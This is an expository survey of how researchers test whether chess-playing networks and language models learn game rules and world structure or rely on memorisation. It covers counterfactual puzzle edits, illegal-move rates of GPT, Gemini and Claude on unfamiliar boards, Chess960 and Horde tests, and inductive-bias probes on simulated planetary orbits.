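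A model that has learned only to move a rook to the back rank against three unmoved pawns will play e1e8 on both boards. A model that always captures next to the king with its queen will get the first board wrong, because the knight recaptures. To get both right, a model must account for which squares the knight can reach.

The tester must ask for checkmate in one move. If the tester asked only for a winning move, both answers would be correct on the second board, because e1e8 still wins there a move later.

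The test also needs control edits that leave the answer unchanged. If White's pawn moves from h2 to h3 on the first board, e1e8 is still the only checkmate. Without such controls, a model that changes its move at random after every edit would appear sensitive to the position.

Razlighi and colleagues produced both kinds of edit automatically. For each puzzle, they removed one piece other than a king or moved it to an empty neighbouring square, leaving the start and end squares of the original move unchanged. They then used Stockfish to check whether the original move was still clearly best or another move had clearly replaced it. The table gives percentages for models trained on one million puzzles.

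| Model | Puzzles solved | Kept its move when still best | Kept its move when another was best | Found the new best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator, one step | 50.5 | 94.5 | 48.1 | 31.4 |
| Single-image generator | 31.8 | 62.5 | 42.7 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.0 | 91.8 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, given FEN | 40.9 | 90.5 | 65.6 | 18.2 |
| Copying from the nearest training position | 15.3 | 33.1 | 30.4 | 6.0 |

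The image generators normally start from random noise and turn it into a clear picture over 20 or 30 steps. "One step" means the researchers read the strongest colours after the first step, when several possible moves are still faintly visible. This was usually more accurate than reading the finished picture.

Both models often kept their old move when a decisive change required a new one. The vision-language model did so in 61.1 per cent of cases and the video generator in 48.1 per cent. This 13-point difference is much larger than the margin of error, which is at most 3.8 points for each figure. The video generator found the new best move in less than a third of cases, and about a fifth of its answers were other wrong moves.

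The single-image generator's row shows why the controls are necessary. Of the four trained models, it kept its old move least often, but it also changed its move on more than a third of the control boards, where it should not have. The gap between the two columns is a better measure of sensitivity. It is 46 points for the video generator, 31 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 20 for the single-image generator and 3 for copying.

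These results don't show that generating pictures is a better way to learn chess than generating text, because the video generator learned from whole solutions, not just first moves, and its training pictures marked the legal destinations of the moving piece. In a separate comparison, training on whole solutions instead of first moves raised its accuracy from 33.7 to 41.7 per cent. More data also helped. When trained on three million puzzles, the one-step video generator kept its old move in 37.0 per cent of the decisive cases and found the new one in 45.5 per cent.

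Removing pieces can also show which ones a choice depends on. In puzzles where the solver could win an enemy piece, Razlighi and colleagues removed that piece and measured how strongly the video generator still marked its original move. On a scale where 1 is a full mark, the strength fell by 0.61, compared with only 0.02 when they removed a different enemy piece instead.

### How far ahead a blunder can be seen

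Puzzles measure whether a model finds a good move, but a player also has to avoid bad ones. *Research agenda* (p.b., 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a network trained to predict human moves from positions. Making the network larger had stopped improving its predictions. Its moves looked plausible, but it made mistakes that an opponent could punish at once, such as moving a rook from e8 to e2 and losing it.

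p.b. proposed classifying such mistakes by how many moves ahead a player would have to look to see them. An engine can detect a tactical mistake automatically. Its score drops after the move, and the best continuation it finds loses a piece. If the opponent can take the rook immediately, the player needed to look only one move past their own. If the opponent first has to attack the rook and the king together, and takes the rook after the king has moved away, the player needed to look three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately.

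A tester could then plot the rate of blunders at each depth for models of different sizes. The 2022 proposal was meant to show whether networks begin to calculate as they grow, even after their predictions of human moves have stopped improving. To get the rate, the tester should divide the number of blunders at each depth by the number of positions that offered a chance to blunder at that depth. Otherwise, a model that plays quiet games will seem to calculate better than one that plays sharp games.

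Razlighi and colleagues made a similar measurement for good moves. They recorded the shallowest search depth at which Stockfish chose the correct answer to each puzzle. The table compares the one-step video generator, trained on three million puzzles, with the simple rule of playing a checkmate, capture or check.

| Search depth | Puzzles | Video generator (%) | Simple rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
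| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5 | 23.4 |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8 | 24.1 |

Accuracy drops after depth 1 but then changes little. The depth setting is only a rough guide to how far a person would have to look, because even at depth 1 Stockfish follows sequences of captures to their end and uses an evaluation network trained on deeper searches. Puzzles that needed a depth of 6 or more were also harder in other ways, with an average difficulty rating of 2232, compared with 1649 for the others. Among puzzles of similar difficulty, the video generator solved the deep ones only 2.4 percentage points less often. A good score on deep puzzles doesn't establish that the network looks ahead internally, since it may have learned patterns that usually lead to the same move.

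### Agreement with human players

Some networks are trained instead to predict the move a person will play. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced a well-known example, Maia, in 2020. The usual score is the share of positions in which the network's most probable move matches the one the person played.

Wizwand's *Chess Move Prediction on M1 first 10 plies omitted*, a leaderboard of published results, lists 57.2 per cent for Allie, a more recent model of human play. It lists about 53 per cent for Maia-2 and between 51 and 52 per cent for the original Maia. Several versions of the network in Leela Chess Zero, an engine built to win, score about 43 per cent. The test omits the first ten moves of each game, counting both sides, where well-known openings would make matching easier.

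The engine's lower score doesn't mean it plays worse than Maia, because the score measures agreement with people's moves and a strong engine avoids common human mistakes. A network that predicts people well has to reproduce those mistakes, as the one in the 2022 post did when it gave away its rook.

Perfect agreement is impossible, because people choose different moves in the same position. If half the players at some level choose one move in a position and the rest choose others, no single prediction can be right more than half the time there. A score of 57 per cent may therefore be much closer to the maximum than it looks. A better test would compare the probability the network gives each move with how often people play it.

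In the board game Go, the two kinds of score can differ widely. Razlighi and colleagues compared moves from games between strong amateurs with the choices of KataGo, a strong Go engine, and found that they matched in 39.5 per cent of positions. A network that predicted all of these players' moves would therefore score 100 per cent for agreement but, with KataGo as the oracle, 39.5 per cent for correctness.

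Matching an engine's first choice is an imperfect measure of correctness because a position may have several moves of nearly equal value. Lichess puzzles largely avoid this problem. Of the 10,000 puzzles that Razlighi and colleagues used, only 0.2 per cent had another first move about as good as the answer. For ordinary positions, a fairer measure is how much a move lowers the player's chance of winning.

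### AlphaZero's opening choices

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing only against itself, so its agreement with people can't come from imitation. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared its opening choices during training with five centuries of recorded human games, using the probabilities its network gives to moves before any search.

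To measure how varied the choices were, the researchers used entropy, the average surprisal of a move:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability or frequency of move *a*. A player who chose equally among White's 20 possible first moves would have an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and one who always made the same move would have an entropy of 0.

The entropy of AlphaZero's first move started at 4.32 bits and, after a million training steps, had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three separate training runs. Human play became more varied over time. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, almost every player began with e4, giving an entropy of 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy for top players had risen to 1.87 bits, about as varied as an equal choice among 3.7 moves.

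The difference in direction is clearer than the difference in final values. AlphaZero's training games included deliberate randomness, which left some probability on every first move, even poor ones. The human figures combine the habits of many players, and the early figures depend on the few games that survive.

The researchers also compared replies to the Ruy Lopez, an opening that begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's traditional reply is a6, and another is Nf6, the Berlin defence. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, helped to make it popular. The table gives the percentage probability of each reply in four training runs of AlphaZero.

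| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a6 | 89.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 85.8 |
| Nf6 | 5.5 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 7.7 |

The four runs differed only in their random starting points. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so none of the runs was wrong. But if the runs were scored on how often they agreed with players who always answered a6, two would match every time and the other two never would.

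## Separating learned structure from memorised examples

A language model that answers the Ruy Lopez with a6 may have inferred from the position that the move is good, or it may have memorised the opening because it appeared often in the training data. Unlike AlphaZero, general language models have probably been trained on many chess books, forums and game records. Researchers call a test item contaminated if the item or its answer also appears in the training data. On a contaminated item, a model that has learned the structure of chess and one that has only stored the answer can give the same output.

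A tester needs positions whose answers the model is unlikely to have stored. Such positions are often strange as well as new, and strange positions may be harder for any player. A model could score lower on them because they are unfamiliar, because they are harder, or both.

### Measuring overlap with the training data

If the training data are available, the tester can search them for the test positions. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7 per cent of the boards from their test games were also in their training set, mostly because players repeat popular openings, compared with 1.33 per cent for puzzles. Their largest network solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, and exact repeats can account for at most 1.33 points of that score. On the boards from test games, exact repeats could account for up to 14.7 points, which is enough to hide a real difference between two networks.

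Removing exact copies of test positions from the training data can leave near-duplicates behind. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Ethan Tang removed every position whose FEN line matched a test position from the training puzzles for his small chess model, KinGPT. A filter like this keeps a training position that differs from a test position only in the location of one irrelevant pawn. If it compares whole FEN lines, it also keeps identical boards with different move counters.

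Rotated and reflected boards are another kind of close relative. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, in which a board can have up to eight versions that differ only by rotation or reflection. They split the boards between training and test sets in two ways, once at random and once keeping all versions of a board in the same set. The models learned at a similar rate with both splits. They chose corresponding moves on related boards only 56.7 per cent of the time when those boards were in the training data, and 57.7 per cent when they weren't. These models apparently gained little from seeing a rotated version of a test board, but a better model might gain more. In chess, a tester should keep a position in the same set as its colour-swapped version and, when neither side can castle, its mirror image.

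### Estimating familiarity from a game database

Companies rarely disclose the training data of general language models. Leonard Pleiss, Maximilian Schiffer and Robert von Weizsäcker therefore estimate familiarity from public records of games. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, they use three sets of 500 positions:

- *Opening positions*, which they call within-distribution, each occur at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database. It holds more than 2.7 million games by players rated 2200 or higher.
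- *Random-move positions*, or near-distribution positions, arise after ten random legal moves by each side and don't occur in the database. They keep most of the pieces and much of the usual pawn structure.
- *Random-placement positions*, or out-of-distribution positions, have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. The program allows at most eight pawns and one queen a side, and rejects boards where the player who has just moved is in check.

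Every model received the same prompt, with a FEN line and a request for the best move and a short reason. Stockfish scored each move by its *centipawn loss*, the amount by which the move lowered the player's evaluation, capped at 1,000. The researchers tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT models in September and October 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. They ran each model at its lowest available reasoning setting and also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

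The table shows the results for the GPT models, scored from the moves they gave in UCI notation. The centipawn losses are averages over legal moves only.

| Model | Illegal, opening (%) | Illegal, random-move (%) | Illegal, random-placement (%) | Loss, opening | Loss, random-move | Loss, random-placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 36 | 325 | 535 |
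| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 186 |

The other two models followed the same pattern. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2 per cent in openings to 8.2 and then 51.6 per cent, and Claude's from 2.2 to 17.0 and then 72.0 per cent.

Claude's last figure also partly reflects the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. In 200 of the 500 random-placement positions, Claude started to reason in text, although the prompt asked for a short structured answer, and reached the limit. The researchers counted any answer without a legal move as illegal. When they left out the answers that reached the limit, the rate was 54.3 per cent. The remaining positions may have been easier, so this isn't an estimate of how Claude would have done with a higher limit.

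### Why legality is the cleaner measure

Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on illegal moves than on bad ones. Even a player who understands chess may find it harder to choose a good move in an unfamiliar position. Their comparison engine, Leela Chess Zero, had an average loss of about 4 centipawns in the easiest category and 54 in the hardest, although it learned without human games.

The legality of a chess move depends on rules that are the same in every position, and a player can check it in a limited number of steps without judging whether the move is good. The researchers argue that someone who knows the rules should get slower in strange positions but not break the rules more often. They cite a 2023 experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan, in which people looked for checks on boards that used either normal chess symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed people down,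 but error rates stayed below 1 per cent for both experts and novices.

That experiment used a much simpler task. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test people on the positions in their own study, so they can't say how much the quality of human moves would fall, and their claim about the legality of those moves remains an expectation.

The most striking result is from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, which made illegal moves in more than 10 per cent of random-placement positions. It had ample opportunity to check its moves, since it used about 17,000 tokens per position, five times as many as in openings.

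However, the side to move was in check far more often in random-placement positions (54.0 per cent) than in random-move positions (3.4 per cent) or opening positions (0.4 per cent). A player in check must get out of it immediately, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9 per cent of the random-placement positions with a check (about 59 of 270) and 0.9 per cent of those without one (about 2 of 230). Checks therefore account for nearly all of its apparent difficulty with unfamiliar boards.

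The same isn't true of the weaker models. Without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7 per cent in random-move positions to 51.7 per cent in random-placement positions.

### How difficulty can imitate memorisation

A hypothetical model has memorised nothing and makes illegal moves in 40 per cent of positions with a check and 5 per cent of positions without one, however common the position is. The next table shows its expected results on the three sets, based on the actual share of positions with a check in each set.

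| Positions | Share with a check | Illegal with a check | Illegal without a check | Illegal overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.4% | 40% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Random-move | 3.4% | 40% | 5% | 6.2% |
| Random-placement | 54.0% | 40% | 5% | 23.9% |

The last figure is 0.54 × 40 + 0.46 × 5. The two columns before the last show no effect of familiarity, but a tester who saw only the last column might conclude that the model relies on familiar positions, because its errors become more than four times as common. To avoid this mistake, the tester can compare positions with and without a check separately, or include the same number of each in every set.

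The chance of guessing correctly can also differ between sets. Nagar and Tan's best tic-tac-toe model chose a best move in 83.1 per cent of positions with one or two legal moves, and in 63.6 per cent of those with five or more. Random legal moves would have scored 76.0 and 39.2 per cent. To correct for this, a tester can calculate how much of the available improvement over chance the model achieved:

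corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected scores are about 30 per cent for the positions with few moves and 40 per cent for those with many. The model had seemed better at the positions with few moves only because guessing is easier there.

### Brittle results from chess-trained language models

A model is brittle if a small change to the items or the prompt greatly changes its performance. Tang tested several language models on 600 positions from puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves. They included versions of his own model, KinGPT, that differed mainly in their training positions. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made a legal move 98.5 per cent of the time and a correct move 81.7 per cent of the time. The version trained on positions from whole games played by Stockfish made a legal move 28.3 per cent of the time and a correct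 move 2.2 per cent of the time.

Tang concludes that whether the model makes legal moves depends largely on the kind of position in its training data. But the second version trained on only 54,681 positions, about 244 times fewer than the first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. It would be fairer to train both versions on the same number of positions and test each on both puzzles and ordinary games.

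Changes to the prompt had erratic effects. Tang added a line stating how many moves it would take to give checkmate. This raised the share of legal moves from 5.5 to 20.0 per cent for OpenLLaMA but lowered it from 19.3 to 3.1 per cent for RedPajama, a general model of the same size. ChessGPT is a RedPajama model with further training on chess. Its developers had reported that such information raised its accuracy from 26.5 to 71.4 per cent, but on Tang's puzzles its accuracy rose only from 27.9 to 30.5 per cent, which is within the margin of error. A tester who changes the notation or wording along with the positions could mistake sensitivity to the prompt for a lack of chess knowledge.

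Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores of chess-trained language models. But the success of KinGPT, a smaller model, doesn't show how the larger models get their scores. KinGPT's success also can't be exact recall, because Tang removed the test positions from the training data. KinGPT must have learned something that carries over to new puzzles of a familiar kind.

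### Boards that never occurred in training

Researchers who train a network from scratch can remove a whole type of position from the data. Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million boards from Ruoss and colleagues' 528 million. The removed boards can arise only after a pawn is promoted, such as those with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They then trained a network to choose a move from a FEN line, with no program to block illegal moves. The table shows the network's results in per cent, with Stockfish as the reference for move quality.

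| Test boards | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
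| Random knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The two rows of puzzles are the fairest comparison, because every puzzle has one clearly best move. Removing such boards from training lowered the network's agreement with Stockfish by 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 puzzles per row. The network made four illegal moves on the removed types, all involving pieces pinned to their own king. These errors were rare, since 342 of those boards contained a pin.

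The much lower agreement in game positions with extra pieces is harder to interpret, because these positions usually come from late in a game, and many different moves may win when one side has several queens.

The last row is an extreme test in which White has up to 15 knights and four rooks, and Black has only a king. The network still made legal moves on nine out of ten boards, but the moves were far worse.

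### Chess960 and Horde

In Chess960, the back-rank pieces are shuffled into one of 960 orders, including that of ordinary chess, and both players start with the same order. The rules of movement and the aim don't change, but memorised openings lose most of their value.

The network's agreement with Stockfish is low in Chess960 starting positions partly because there are many reasonable first moves. Its high score for choosing one of Stockfish's top ten moves is also less impressive than it looks, because a starting position has at most 20 legal moves, so a random one would be in the top ten at least half the time. The network's choice of moves is more revealing, as it moved the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 72 per cent of starting positions, compared with 28 per cent for Stockfish. This looks like a pattern learned from ordinary chess, where both are standard first moves.

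In whole games, 99.92 per cent of the network's moves were legal in ordinary chess and 99.36 per cent in Chess960. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it scored 61 per cent in ordinary chess but 36 per cent in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network's choice of opening doesn't explain the lower score.

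Results on Lichess seem to contradict this, since the network was rated 1550 in fast ordinary games and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so shuffled pieces weaken both sides, whereas Stockfish searches for moves the same way in either game. But the network faced quite different opponents in the two games. In ordinary chess, 14 per cent of its games were against people and its average opponent was rated 1572, compared with 57 per cent and 2041 in Chess960. A player rated 470 points below the opposition should score about 6 per cent, but the network scored 30 per cent in Chess960. The opponents' ratings may have varied widely, so the network's similar ratings are weak evidence that it plays both games equally well.

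Horde changes the aim as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network made legal moves 95.96 per cent of the time but finished last in its tournament with a score of 15 per cent, winning 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. It could therefore apply most of the movement rules in a game it had never seen, but it couldn't adapt its play well enough to compete.

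### Which kinds of novelty cause failure

These studies appear to disagree about whether networks follow the rules in unfamiliar positions, but they varied different things.

| What is new | Network | Legal moves | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece counts or bishop placement, in puzzles | Chess-only network | 99.6% | almost unchanged |
| Back-rank order, in whole games | Chess-only network | 99.4% | weaker against engines |
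| Starting position and aim (Horde) | Chess-only network | 96.0% | very weak |
| Ten random moves a side | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 79.0% | much worse |
| Ten random moves a side | GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | worse |
| Random placement | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 35.0% | no better than random legal moves |
| Random placement | GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 87.6% | much worse |

The chess-only network learned from more than 500 million boards with a recommended move for each, so it isn't surprising that it was more reliable than general language models. Its tests also depended less on the rules about check. In the boards with random knights and rooks, for example, White can't be in check, because Black has only a king. In the language models' tests, random placement put the moving side in check more than half the time, and the models made most of their errors in those positions.

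Testing both kinds of model on the same boards would show how much of the contrast comes from the models. Pleiss and colleagues suggest using their random-placement positions to test Ruoss and colleagues' networks. The version trained to predict the best move is the suitable one to test, because it made legal moves at least 99.5 per cent of the time on ordinary boards without a filter for illegal moves. Without the filter, the version trained to estimate the value of each move picked a legal one on only 0.5 per cent of ordinary test boards, because its training had never included illegal moves.

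### Measuring the effect of familiarity

A tester can combine the useful parts of these studies in four steps.

1. *Measure the overlap.* Search the training data for the test positions, ignoring move counters and including symmetrical versions. If the data are secret, count how often each position occurs in a large game database.
2. *Vary one kind of novelty at a time.* Keep the notation and prompt fixed while changing the position, and the starting position fixed while changing the aim. The random games in Chess-World-Model and the random openings in Balogh and Jelasity's attacks are two further kinds of novelty, and each needs a comparison set of similar length.
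3. *Check the difficulty.* Compare the sets for pieces, legal moves, checks, pins and the chance of guessing correctly, then match them or analyse the differences separately. Give a sample of each set to people who know the rules.
4. *Report the slope.* Show how the score changes with familiarity, not just the average.

The third step matters even for Chess960. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, measured how hard it is to pick out the best move by comparing its engine score with that of the second-best move. If the gap is Δ centipawns, the difficulty in bits is:

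*S*(Δ) = log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10))

Two equally good moves give 1 bit, a gap of 10 centipawns between them gives 0.45 bits, and a gap of 50 gives about 0.01. The constant 10 is roughly the smallest difference a grandmaster can notice. The totals over the first ten moves of each side ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits across the 960 starting positions, and ordinary chess was close to the average. By this measure, a test on all the positions would therefore be about as difficult as ordinary chess, while a test on a handful could be much easier or harder.

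This measure suits a benchmark that accepts only the engine's first choice. It is less suitable for one based on centipawn loss, because a position with two equally good moves counts as difficult even though neither move loses anything. Barthelemy calculated these totals with a fairly shallow search (depth 15), so a tester should check the chosen positions with a deeper one.

For the slope, suppose a position occurs *n* times in the database and has difficulty *d*. The tester can fit the equation

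score = *a* + *b* log₁₀(1 + *n*) + *c d*

to the results. Here *b* estimates how much the score rises when a position becomes about ten times as common and its difficulty stays the same. Common positions nearly always come from openings, so the estimate is more reliable if all the positions have similar material and come from the same stage of the game. Pleiss and colleagues propose a related improvement to their own test, using rare positions that can arise in real games and match the common ones in material and number of legal moves. They don't think a tester can ever match everything, because an unusual structure is part of what makes a position unfamiliar.

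Two models can have the same average and very different slopes. One might make legal moves in 80 per cent of positions in each of three sets, and another in 98, 84 and 58 per cent. The slope alone can also mislead. From openings to random placement, the share of legal moves fell by 33 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 62 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. GPT-3.5's share fell less because it made so few legal moves in openings, not because it depended less on familiar positions.

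Ratios have the opposite problem when a model does very well on familiar positions. With illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as large in random-placement positions as in openings when it used minimal reasoning, and 25 times as large when it used moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues describe this as a wider relative gap, but the difference between the two losses shrank from roughly 800 centipawns to fewer than 300. The ratio grew only because the loss in openings had become so small. A benchmark should therefore report the score at every level of familiarity alongside any slope or ratio.

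## Testing in domains without complete rules

Most of the chess tests rely on a program that lists the legal moves in any position. No program can list the valid continuations of a patient's history or a piece of music. A compiler can check that code follows the grammar of its language, but not that it does what its author intended. In physics the equations may be exact, but a network that predicts the positions of objects makes small errors rather than illegal moves. Accurate predictions also don't show which equations, if any, the network has learned.

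A tester can instead start with a hypothesis about the state, such as the masses, positions and velocities of a planet and its star, and check whether the network relies on that state when it learns something new. If nobody can write down the state, methods that psychologists developed for human experts may still work.

### Learning from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a network by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a small set of new examples. A few examples can't determine the answers for all other inputs, so the network has to extrapolate. Its *inductive bias* is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. A network that has learned a domain's state should tend to extrapolate using rules that depend on that state.

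The simplest version of the test has a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take 100 histories, attach the label of the state each one leads to, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time.

For example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay. The histories "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both lead to position 2. The fine-tuned network should therefore make the same prediction after both, whichever label position 2 has. The test doesn't score accuracy because the 100 examples may leave out a state, in which case either label is a reasonable guess.

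Let φ(*x*) be the state after history *x*, and *m*ᴅ(*x*) the network's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The test produces two scores, for respecting state (R-IB) and distinguishing state (D-IB):

R-IB = *P*( *m*ᴅ(*x*) = *m*ᴅ(*x′*) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x′*) )

D-IB = 1 − *P*( *m*ᴅ(*x*) = *m*ᴅ(*x′*) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x′*) )

R-IB and D-IB resemble the compression and distinction tests, but they compare what the network learns next instead of which continuations it accepts. A network that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have an unadjusted D-IB of only about 0.5. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

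For numerical answers, they measure how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another, across all the datasets:

*I*(*x*, *x′*) = −min E[ ℓ( *h*(*m*ᴅ(*x*)), *m*ᴅ(*x′*) ) ], over all *h* in a chosen set of functions

Here ℓ is a measure of error and E is the average over datasets. They calculate the same quantity, *I*\*, for an oracle that receives the true state and learns from the same datasets. The network's inductive bias is then

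IB(*a*, *b*) = E[ *I*(*x*, *x′*) | *a* ≤ *I*\*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *b* ]

for a series of ranges from *a* to *b*. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of IB against the oracle's values follows a 45-degree line.

### The planetary-orbit experiment

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let him predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's laws later explained the ellipses through forces and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's laws.

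They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

For the inductive-bias test, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which each answer was a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones, and the plotted results were far from the 45-degree line.

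The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict force directly. By Newton's law, the force between a star and a planet is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, they applied *symbolic regression* to five samples of the network's predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

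| Predictions | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times when it was given the predictions of an oracle that knew the true state.

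Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network lacks Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and when no short formula fits well, a search can easily return a different poorly fitting formula each time.

Another difficulty built into the task was that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network couldn't infer from the positions because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. This network's formula was *m*₁/exp(*r*), which is also wrong.

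A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems and the models are now over a year old, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

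### The same test on a line and in Othello

The researchers also trained five kinds of network on the five-position line and on Othello. Every network's top prediction was always legal on the line and was legal at least 99.2 per cent of the time in Othello. The table shows their scores after this training, with an untrained Transformer for comparison.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
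|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning to predict Othello moves barely changed the Transformer's R-IB but lowered its D-IB. This may be partly because the networks group boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and every network distinguished such pairs less well than other pairs. For the Transformer, D-IB was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. Boards with the same legal moves may also be alike in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the moves themselves cause the grouping.

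A useful score should predict how well a network learns real tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which player has more discs. Vafa and colleagues combined their scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported that it correlated with accuracy on three such tasks, with coefficients of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They took this as evidence that networks with better scores learn new tasks better.

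However, the paper reported the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The main cause is an untrained RNN with a ratio of about 23, while no other network has a ratio above 5. Its predictions differed for almost every pair of histories, which gave it a D-IB of 0.990 and made the ratio's denominator very small. R-IB alone has positive correlations with accuracy, from about 0.5 to 0.8, but these come from only ten networks. A benchmark should report the two scores separately.

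The untrained Transformer matched the trained one on R-IB and beat it on D-IB. After fine-tuning, however, it correctly judged which player had more discs only 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for the trained one. Training on Othello had therefore given the network something useful for learning about the board that neither score detected.

### Whether the fine-tuning causes the failure

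A network might represent the state but fail the test because fine-tuning doesn't use that representation. Park (2026) shows in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* that something like this can happen. He trained a network on seven geometry tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network never received coordinates, but a linear probe could read them from its activations. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one task at a time.

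After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities to a significant degree in all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. The cities' location didn't cause this failure, because when Park included them in the original training, the network placed them as accurately as any others. A tester who used only the distance task could have wrongly concluded that the network had no map. Park's result doesn't establish why the orbit network failed, because his networks had to learn new places, while the orbit network had to learn a new quantity for a familiar kind of system.

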